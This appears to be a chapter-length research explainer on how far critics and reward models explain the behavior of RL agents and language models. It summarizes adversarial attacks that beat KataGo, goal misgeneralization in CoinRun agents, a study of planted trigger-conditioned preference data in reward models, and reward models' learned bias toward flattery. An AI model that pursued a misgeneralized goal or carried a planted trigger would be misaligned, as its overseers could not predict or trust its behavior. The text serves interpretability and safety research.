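Splitting a value into components adds another way to be wrong, because errors in the components can cancel in the total. The delivery robot preferred the tunnel to the bridge by 4 in total. If the critic overstates the tunnel's advantage in time by 5 and understates its advantage in safety by 5, the total is unaffected, but the explanation misstates how much time and safety each contributed.

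| Type of reward | True difference | Critic's error | Critic's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +6 | +5 | +11 |
| Safety | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Comfort | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Energy | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Wear | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The total is exactly right and so is the choice, but the chart now shows the tunnel as the less safe route. The minimal sufficient explanation also changes, from "time and safety against energy and wear" to "time against energy". A designer who read the chart might try to fix a safety problem the robot doesn't have.

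Because these errors cancel in the total, a reader has to compare each component with the rewards of its own type that follow, as MacGlashan and colleagues did in Lunar Lander. (More training can reduce such errors, but not the ones that HRA's learning rule builds in.)

### Critics that miss the true value but help training

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the critics of agents trained to control simulated robots with PPO and a related method, TRPO. On a walking task, the critics predicted their training targets well, even on data they had not seen, but their estimates of the true values were off by about 50%.

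Each of the critic's training targets is its previous estimate plus an estimated advantage, which also depends on the critic. The critic can therefore match its targets closely while both are far from the true values.

These poor critics were still useful. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the baseline, the agents earned almost ten times less reward. The learned critic made the updates only modestly less noisy than having no baseline, but that was enough to affect reward. A nearly exact value function reduced the noise much more. As the baseline argument suggests, an agent's success is weak evidence that its critic's values are accurate.

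A critic can also be out of date. Wang and colleagues argue that in many control tasks a small change to the policy can change its true value sharply, so the critic needs more updates than the policy to keep up. During training, the true value often grows much faster than the critic's predictions. A reader who inspects such a critic gets a description of an earlier, worse agent. The lag depends partly on the software, since the default number of critic updates per round of TRPO ranges from 5 to 80 in the four libraries Wang and colleagues list.

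### A language model's critic, step by step

Language models allow an unusually direct test of a critic, because a program can stop an answer at any point and have the model finish it many times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues did this in *VinePPO* (2025) for models trained with PPO to solve math problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a half-written solution is essentially the probability that the model will get the answer right. They estimated this probability by generating 256 continuations from each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03.

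By the usual measure, the critics were good. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v is the true value, v̂ the critic's estimate and v̄ the average true value. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic for their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail and low values to ones almost certain to succeed. By the end of training, it was within 0.05 of the true value 65% of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

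Both results can hold because they concern different comparisons. Explained variance is computed over all states together, and much of the spread there may come from easy problems with values near 1 and hard ones with values near 0. The five next steps all continue the same half-written solution, and most steps in these solutions hardly changed the chance of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 over all states and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.18. The explained variance is then 1 − 0.18²/0.4², or about 0.8. Now suppose that the true values of the five possible next steps have a standard deviation of only 0.03. If the critic's errors for these steps are independent, it will pick the best step about 26% of the time.

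Small differences in value between steps may not be the whole reason the critic often failed to pick the best one. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average result of a few fresh continuations, nine by default. It picked the best step far more often, so the differences were large enough to detect. Sampling has the advantage of being almost exact when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail, but the critic made large errors even in those cases.

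The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the early steps resemble ones from training, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more. Both models in the study are small by current standards, and a larger critic might do better.

Replacing the critic let VinePPO reach PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 to 9 times fewer updates, depending on the model. PPO used λ = 1 here, so by the baseline argument the critic's errors should have added noise but no bias. The gain therefore probably came from less noisy updates.

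The ranking result matters most for explanation. When a critic can't rank the possible next steps, coloring a solution by its values is a poor way to find the step where it went wrong. Estimating the chance of success from fresh continuations at each step works better. In one problem, the model was given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and had to find g(4). It set out to calculate f(4) when it should have looked for the x at which f(x) = 4. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step and didn't change at any other. The drop identifies the step that ruined the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that step.

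### Checking a critic before quoting it

The most direct check is to compare the critic's predictions with the returns from rollouts, which are fresh runs of the policy from the same state. To test an action value, the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. The returns must measure what the critic was trained to predict, so they need the same discount. For SAC, they must also include the bonus for randomness, and for a drSARSA agent, the rollouts must include its random exploratory moves.

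Comparing a critic's average estimate with the average return over many states is easier than running rollouts from each state, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A comparison of this kind revealed DDPG's overestimation. It can detect a general bias, but not whether the value of a particular state is right.

Distinguishing two actions takes many more rollouts when their success rates are close. If each action leads to success about half the time and their success rates differ by d, we need roughly 2/d² rollouts of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is 200 for a difference of 0.1, 800 for 0.05 and 20,000 for 0.01. When we can't run enough rollouts to separate two actions, it is more honest to say the choice was close than to list reasons for it.

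Explaining why an agent chose one action over another depends on how the critic ranks the actions, so that ranking needs its own test. The reader samples several actions in the same state, uses rollouts to find the best one, and compares how often the critic ranks it first with the rate expected from guessing. Reporting the results separately for large and small gaps in return helps, because a critic may be reliable when the gaps are large and useless when they are small. The test should include actions the agent rarely takes, because explanations also rely on their values.

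Without a simulator, a less demanding option is to train several critics from different random starting points and compare their estimates. If three critics assign a higher value to the tunnel and two to the bridge, the ranking is too uncertain to explain. Agreement is weaker evidence, because critics that learn from the same experience have the same gaps in their data. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that even the two critics of double Q-learning aren't fully independent, because each uses the other's estimates in its targets. TD3's two critics share the same targets, so an error in those targets shifts both estimates in the same direction and doesn't show up as a difference between them.

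## When the policy acts against its critic

A critic can pass all of these checks and still mislead someone who uses it to explain an action, because the checks compare the critic's values with returns, not with what the policy does. For the agent that flips a coin at every step, an accurate critic assigns 0.67 to state 3 and 0.17 to state 1, so going down from state 2 leads to the higher-valued state. The agent still goes up half the time, and the critic's values don't explain those steps.

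A wrong critic can still help predict an agent's behavior if the policy makes the same mistake. If the critic overrates a situation and the agent acts on that overestimate, anyone who reads the critic can foresee how the agent will go wrong. If the agent instead acts against the critic's estimates, the same reading leads to a false prediction.

### A losing Go program that predicted a win

KataGo is a Go program that works much like AlphaZero. Its network has a policy output, trained to imitate the moves that the search selects, and a value output, trained to predict who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo evaluated 4,096 positions per move, enough to outplay any human, even though the attacker loses to amateurs.

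In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group that forms a ring, slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

In one game that a Go expert annotated, the attacker began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move and won by a wide margin, but after move 189 nothing could save them. A high estimate before move 189 was therefore correct about the position, assuming good play, and wrong only about how KataGo would play. After move 189, the same estimate would have been wrong about the position too.

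The estimate helps explain why KataGo didn't defend. At the last chance to save the ring, defending wins and most other moves lose, so the true difference in value is close to 1. If KataGo estimates about a 99% chance of winning whether or not it defends, that difference almost disappears, and its values provide no reason to defend. But the estimate doesn't explain which move KataGo played instead. When many moves are worth about 99%, the choice depends on tiny differences in value and on the policy's probabilities.

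Longer searches provide some evidence that the evaluations affected the choice. Wang and colleagues had KataGo search for longer in ten positions from lost games, each the last from which it could still have won.

| Positions evaluated | Winning move ranked first (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

A longer search reaches positions closer to the capture, where the danger is easier to evaluate, but it also explores more of the moves to which the policy assigns low probability. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value output. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million evaluations per move, a billion evaluations still didn't produce a winning move.

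The policy output makes the same mistake even when the values aren't used. With search switched off, KataGo plays directly from its policy, and the attacker won all 1,048 games. The policy may have picked up the mistake by imitating searches that relied on bad values, or both outputs may depend on the same faulty features. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for shared features. When they changed one stone to break a ring, the network's activity changed mainly in a few channels of one layer. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in a similar way.

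If shared features cause both the 99% estimate and the failure to defend, neither fully explains the other. Researchers could test this by correcting only the value output for positions with rings. If KataGo then defended, its value estimates would have been part of the cause of the failure.

### An estimate that matched the move without choosing it

An earlier attack by the same researchers shows more clearly that a value can be consistent with an action without causing it. In 247 of 250 games, the attack tricked KataGo, again playing without search, into passing when the rules counted the game as lost. After KataGo's last move, the value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

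Passing would be sensible for a player that far ahead, so the estimate makes the pass understandable. It also shows that KataGo misjudged the score, which a reader could not learn from the pass alone. But the policy output alone chose the move. The values could have influenced it only during training, through the searches that the policy learned to imitate.

Something similar can happen in actor-critic training. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes an agent that must bid above a threshold to win an auction. Bids just above the threshold were worth about 15 and bids below it about 10, but the critic ranked them the other way around, so its advantage estimates pushed the policy toward losing bids. The critic's error explains how the policy learned to bid too low, even though a trained agent of this kind can act without its critic.

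### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's value estimates don't show why it misjudges rings, which are groups of stones that loop back on themselves. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go networks struggle with these groups, which are rare in normal games. One possible mechanism is that the network counts a group's empty neighboring points by passing totals from stone to stone. Around a ring, it could count the same points more than once and rate the group as safe. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports badly wrong values for another rare pattern, in which a player gives up stones in order to capture in return, and suggests that the cause may again be a lack of training examples.

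Convolutional networks, the kind KataGo uses, typically pass information between neighboring points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, which isn't limited to neighboring points. That program also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

Versions of KataGo that had trained on positions with rings no longer lost to the original attacker. After the attacker trained further, though, it won up to 92% of its games using a slightly different ring. The new rings were no harder for people to handle. A critic that values the tested rings correctly may therefore still be wrong about others.

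### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a policy that acts against its critic. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

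The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, to find out what it had learned. Its values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Up to this point, the critic is informative. Its values don't depend on the coin, and the agent mostly ignores the coin. Someone who ran this test before moving any coins could have predicted the failure.

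Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask depended on the agents' internal state, they asked only after they had made a mistake. Further analysis suggests that this internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed moved coins less often than they calculated an agent that couldn't see the coins would, so the coin may have had some effect on its policy.

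### Do the attributions contradict this?

The earlier CoinRun attributions showed coins raising the value, which seems to conflict with these findings. But the network from that study also ignores coins that aren't at the end of the level. When researchers repeated the attributions on levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Several features responded to coins together with something else, such as buzzsaws or colored ground, but none detected coins wherever they were.

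One of the researchers behind the original attributions gave several reasons for caution about this comparison:

- The network had trained on an older version of CoinRun whose images look slightly different, so the test levels differed in more than the position of the coin.
- The researchers used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to calculate attributions. A coin feature might still affect the value but too weakly to be chosen. Choosing the features on ordinary levels first would avoid this problem.
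- A smaller attribution could mean that the network detects the coin less strongly, or that the coin, once detected, has less effect on the value. Both are probably true to some extent.
- The researchers interpreted each feature from the images that activate it most. Coins can appear in most of those images even if they contribute little to the feature.

The test with 950 images avoids these problems because it used an agent trained on the newer version and compared the critic's output directly. It gives stronger evidence that the coin has little effect on the value. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps for their own agent, in which the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that the maps alone don't rule out some role for the coin.

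### Walking through the wall

Langosco and colleagues studied an agent whose critic gave high values to the end of the level, which suggested that the agent was trying to get to the wall there. They tested this by making the wall passable. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. But the agent walked through, as happened all 114 times an agent reached the wall. They argue that an agent whose goal matched its critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, and conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

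The behavior is not in doubt, but a peak in V doesn't mean that the agent should stay there. In training, the position next to the coin had the highest value because one more step to the right would collect the reward. That step was worth 10, while waiting for one step first was worth 9.99 with the discount of 0.999 used here. The best action was therefore to leave the state with the highest value, which V(s′) alone doesn't show. When the agent steps into the passable wall, it takes the action that both its training and an accurate critic would have supported on an ordinary level.

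The conflict is clearer once the agent has passed the wall. Moving right no longer brings a reward, and the states behind it have higher values. Turning back has the higher r + γV(s′), but the agent never turns back.

However, neither the actor nor the critic had trained on anything beyond the wall, because every successful episode had ended at the coin. The critic's lower values there may reflect unfamiliar images rather than a preference for the wall. An agent that keeps moving right and finds no coin gets a return of 0, so these lower values are also more accurate, and the critic's biggest error is the peak at the wall.

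If researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only the critic on levels with passable walls and no coin at the end, the peak would disappear because no reward follows, but the agent would still walk through the wall. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the critic's predictions still reflect levels where the wall meant a coin.

Even so, the experiment refutes one natural explanation, that the agent ran right in order to be at the wall. An agent with that goal should have stopped there or turned back when the episode didn't end. The rule "it moves right wherever it is" predicts what happened in all 114 cases. A reader relying on the critic would have made the wrong prediction about the wall, even though the critic was a good guide to how the agent treats coins.

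Whether moving right is a goal or just a habit is a separate question. Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behavior. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. They calculated these probabilities only for simulated paths in a small grid, not for CoinRun. An agent can meet this definition without representing the goal internally.

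### Why the actor and critic use different cues

On the training levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end are always in the same place, so the agent can't learn from the rewards which one matters. The actor and critic also have different tasks. The actor can do well by always moving right, apart from avoiding obstacles. But this rule doesn't help the critic predict the return, because it applies at every stage of a level. The critic needs signs of how likely the agent is to finish, and a wall that appears only at the end is a good sign.

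*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training may leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behavior than the intended one in only a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this one when α is no larger than ε. In Langosco and colleagues' main experiment, α was essentially zero.

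This result shows only that training can fail. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest finding and training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. This should help the actor learn the intended goal, but their theory is about policies and doesn't guarantee that the critic will learn the same cues.

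Garcin and colleagues' comparison of shared and separate networks relied on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is the uncertainty about a quantity, or about two quantities together. A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If Y is a copy of X, the pair also has only 1 bit, so I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If Y is a separate flip, the pair has 2 bits and I = 0.

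The table gives their results for PPO on the Procgen games, which include CoinRun. Z stands for the features a network extracts from an observation, and Z′ for the features it extracts one step later. The percentages show the change from shared to separate networks.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
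| I(Z; V) | Predicting the return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Identifying the action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The largest difference is in the last row, and Garcin and colleagues' assembly line helps to explain it. The actor needs to detect whether the current part is defective, which may not help predict the next part, while the critic needs the number of parts left, which changes predictably at every step. An agent with only the critic's features would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

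The critic's features therefore contain more information about how a game unfolds, which fits Naderi and colleagues' view that a critic needs an implicit model of its world to predict rewards well. But even if the critic models changes in the world well, it may be a poor model of how the policy chooses actions.

In Langosco and colleagues' passable-wall experiment, the actor and critic shared their convolutional layers, so the difference between them must have arisen at least partly in the later layers, which can weight the same features differently. Garcin and colleagues' results suggest that fully separate networks would diverge more, but they didn't test their agents on levels where cues that usually appear together no longer do. Repeating the passable-wall experiment with both shared and fully separate networks would show whether sharing features makes a critic a better guide to its policy.

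## Reward models as explanations of language model behavior

In the cases so far, the designer wrote the reward and the agent learned the critic. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward is learned too. The critic helps little in explaining such a model because it often can't rank the possible next steps, and models trained with GRPO have no critic. The remaining candidate is the reward model, whose scores many people read as the reason a chatbot answers as it does.

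A finished chatbot usually runs without its reward model, so the model's scores can explain the chatbot's answers only through their effect on training. The exception is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates several answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Changing the scores can then change the choice without retraining, as with a greedy agent.

### What the scores would explain after perfect training

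Developers rarely train a policy on the score alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual objective, which is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving the policy π away from π₀, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). The best possible policy is

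π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. The result depends on where the model started:

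| Starting probability of the better answer | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

With β = 0.5, a model that gave the better answer 1% of the time before training still gives the worse answer 93% of the time afterward. The reward model explains why the better answer became more common, but it is still rare because the starting model rarely gave it. A reward model therefore explains how training changed the model's behavior, but it explains the behavior as a whole only when β is small or the starting model did not strongly favor one answer.

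SAC's target policy has the same form, except that it has no starting model, so only the values matter there.

Real training also stops short of this optimum. A policy learns only from answers it generates, and an answer with a starting probability of one in a million may never appear in training. Its probability would then be unlikely to rise to 2.2%, whatever score it would have received.

Scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so scores of 3 on one prompt and −2 on another don't show which prompt the model handles better. Potential-based shaping similarly shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount without changing the best policy.

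### Reading a reward out of the policy

The formula for the best policy can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is called the implicit reward. In the example that starts at 50%, the implicit rewards are 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) = 0.28 and 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5) = −0.72. In the example that starts at 1%, they are 0.97 and −0.03. The two implicit rewards in each example differ by exactly 1, like the original rewards, although the two policies behave very differently.

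Rafailov and colleagues use this to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula fits people's preferences, so the trained policy serves as its own reward model.

Explaining a model's behavior by its implicit reward is close to circular. Saying that a model favors an answer because its implicit reward is high only restates that the answer became more likely. We can even compute an implicit reward for a training run that never happened. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked what reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2. They weighted the difference in log probability by how likely the two models were to produce each token, so that tokens neither model would ever write didn't dominate the results. For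 the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the token with the highest implicit reward was "Freedom", and "Love" was second from the bottom. The implicit reward summarizes well how the two models differ, but it didn't cause the difference, because nobody trained one into the other.

Predicting preferences about new answers is a harder test of an implicit reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's internal representation of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models on the same data. In a small test, the approved answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit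 ones were right only about 2% of the time.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the implicit models had the paraphrases almost exactly backward. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, training an implicit model to raise the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning, particularly if both use tokens that are likely in the same place. They prove that, for one-token answers and with the network's internal representations held fixed, an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens it never saw in training.

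On realistic data the results were more mixed. The table shows the average accuracy for six language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62% | 72% |
| Math | Similar math | 97% | 97% |
| Math | Math in a different style | 99% | 52% |
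| Math | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Explicit models handled new wording better, but implicit models did better when moving from chat to math and code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, four explicit models averaged between 61.9 and 70.0, while an implicit model of similar size, a DPO-trained Llama, averaged 55.4, though these models also differ in their training data.

Low accuracy here means that the implicit reward predicts people's preferences poorly, though it still describes exactly how the policy's probabilities changed. An explicit reward model can predict those preferences well even when the policy behaves differently from what the model rewards.

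Even a highly accurate implicit reward can mislead readers about what a model writes. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the model never produced a correct route when it had to write one itself. This is possible because, by the formula, the model only has to make correct routes exp(δ/β) times more likely to rank them higher by a margin δ, which makes little difference if they were almost impossible to begin with.

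### Named objectives

Most explicit reward models output a single number, which, like a single Q-value, doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts ratings on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network uses the prompt to assign each objective a weight, so that safety can count for more when a request is dangerous.

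Because the weights depend only on the prompt, the difference between two answers' scores is exactly the sum of one term per objective. Suppose ArmoRM used only helpfulness and safety. Answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. On a math question with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, helpfulness adds 0.27 to A's lead and safety subtracts 0.07, so A scores 0.20 higher overall. If a policy were trained to the optimum with β = 0.1, the helpfulness term would raise the odds of A over B by a factor of exp(2.7), and the safety term would lower them by a factor of exp(0.7). In theory, the named objectives could therefore explain the change in the policy as well as the score.

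Most of the 19 objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They choose the multiple that makes the correlation zero over a reference dataset. This removes the bias only on average, so an adjusted score could still reward length in chat and penalize it in code.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The comparison shows that naming the objectives didn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't test whether a policy trained on ArmoRM would become more helpful on the prompts where helpfulness has a large weight.

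### Features inside the reward model

Another approach looks for the reasons inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a very large set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one in the middle of a language model, discarded all the later layers and computed the reward as

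r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where z is the strength of each feature and w is its learned weight. GPT-4o then described the features from the texts that activated them. A feature for harmful advice, such as how to steal credit cards, had a negative weight, and one for privacy and ethics had a positive weight.

Some of the feature descriptions are loose. The feature labeled "derogatory and offensive" was also active for a mild joke about tourists in a bar and for advice to live frugally under an alias.

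To test the features, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while other scores hardly moved. The formula guarantees that the feature affects the reward whenever it is active, so the test shows that it is active mainly on good answers to safety questions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, slightly above the much larger models in the comparison. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety features in an existing reward model in a similar way and uses them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean.

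Dividing up the score of an ordinary reward model is less reliable. The score is a weighted sum of the network's final activity, and every layer contributes to that activity, so each layer's share is easy to calculate. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these shares with an intervention that swaps one part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and records how the score changes. Over about 695 pairs of answers, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so the parts with the largest shares were not the ones that changed the score most when swapped. This is probably because later layers respond to the change and other parts can do the same job. Zhang and colleagues' design feeds the features directly into the sum, so this problem arises only for the layers before the features.

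### Searching for the best and worst answers

Researchers can also treat the reward model as a black box and score every possible short answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope". It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". The researchers suspect that training against harmful answers taught some models to give low scores to any mention of certain groups.

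The search covers every one-token answer, so it can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. But a high score doesn't mean a trained policy will use the word. The small Gemma-based model scored "felicity" at 4.47 and "love" at 4.34. With β = 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of "felicity" against "love" by about 3.5. If the starting model wrote "love" a thousand times as often as "felicity", the trained model would still write "love" almost 300 times as often. When the researchers looked at the probabilities of fine-tuned language models, common words such as "The" and "A" dominated, though they note that a different prompt might have changed this.

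Christian and colleagues (2026) traced part of these scores to the language models that the reward models were built from. In answers to positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The original language models differed in the same way. When the researchers trained reward models from both on the same 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With roughly 100,000 preferences or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely closed, but a gap between those two and Qwen, a third model family, did not.

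If a policy and its reward model both come from Gemma, both may favor "love" because of what Gemma learned before anyone collected preference data. Their agreement would look like evidence that the reward model shaped the policy, even if training had not changed the policy. To rule this out, we have to compare the trained policy with the model it started from.

### Does the policy follow its reward model?

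These readings of a reward model don't show what a policy learns from it. The most direct test is to change the reward model, train again and see whether the policy changes accordingly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes such a test, in which a reward model selects the best of several candidate answers and a policy trains on the selections. The researchers repeat this with the reward model adjusted to different degrees on political questions, harmful requests and flattery. All the other training examples stay the same, so any difference between the training sets comes from the reward model.

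*BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model to remove its bias toward long and flattering answers, then used GRPO to train two small language models on the original and edited scores. The policies trained on the edited scores were less wordy and less flattering, without a loss of quality. Best-of-N selection also improved. This is good evidence that the reward model's biases caused some of the wordiness and flattery.

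Papers disagree about how much of a reward model's bias a trained policy inherits. Nadaf's paper asserts that an optimized policy inherits a reward model's wrong preferences exactly and often amplifies them. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured much weaker transmission. In its experiment, planted preference data favored a particular kind of answer when a document in the prompt contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward model's score for that kind of answer by 0.48 and 0.53, while the corresponding measure for the trained policy was 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% as much.

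These percentages are not a general rate. At β = 0.5, perfect training on a score difference of 0.48 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 72%, but only from 1% to 2.6%. The same bias in the reward model can therefore have a large or a barely visible effect on the policy, depending on how likely the answer was before training. A smaller β would increase the effect. *Behavioral Canaries* also attributes the weakening to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

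A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, even though one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other's performance collapsed.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests that one reason is that benchmarks count every wrong ranking equally. Misranking two answers that the policy never writes has no effect, but overrating an answer it often writes can ruin training. Giving more weight to harmful errors usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores predict best-of-N results well, where the reward model picks from several answers the policy has written. For reinforcement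 learning, it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

### Does the policy pursue reward?

Even if a reward model fully accounted for how training changed a policy, the policy might contain nothing that represents reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents generally won't value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or do the task, but not both.

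His argument is about what reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each reward triggers a training update that strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as a rule to grab trash when it is in view. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the update doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

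One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that always goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favors agents that go to red objects as much as it favors agents that seek reward. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run to the right. Turner also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, but this is not people's main aim.

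Another objection is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. But those proofs, including the one for drQ, assume that the agent tries every action, and Turner notes that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

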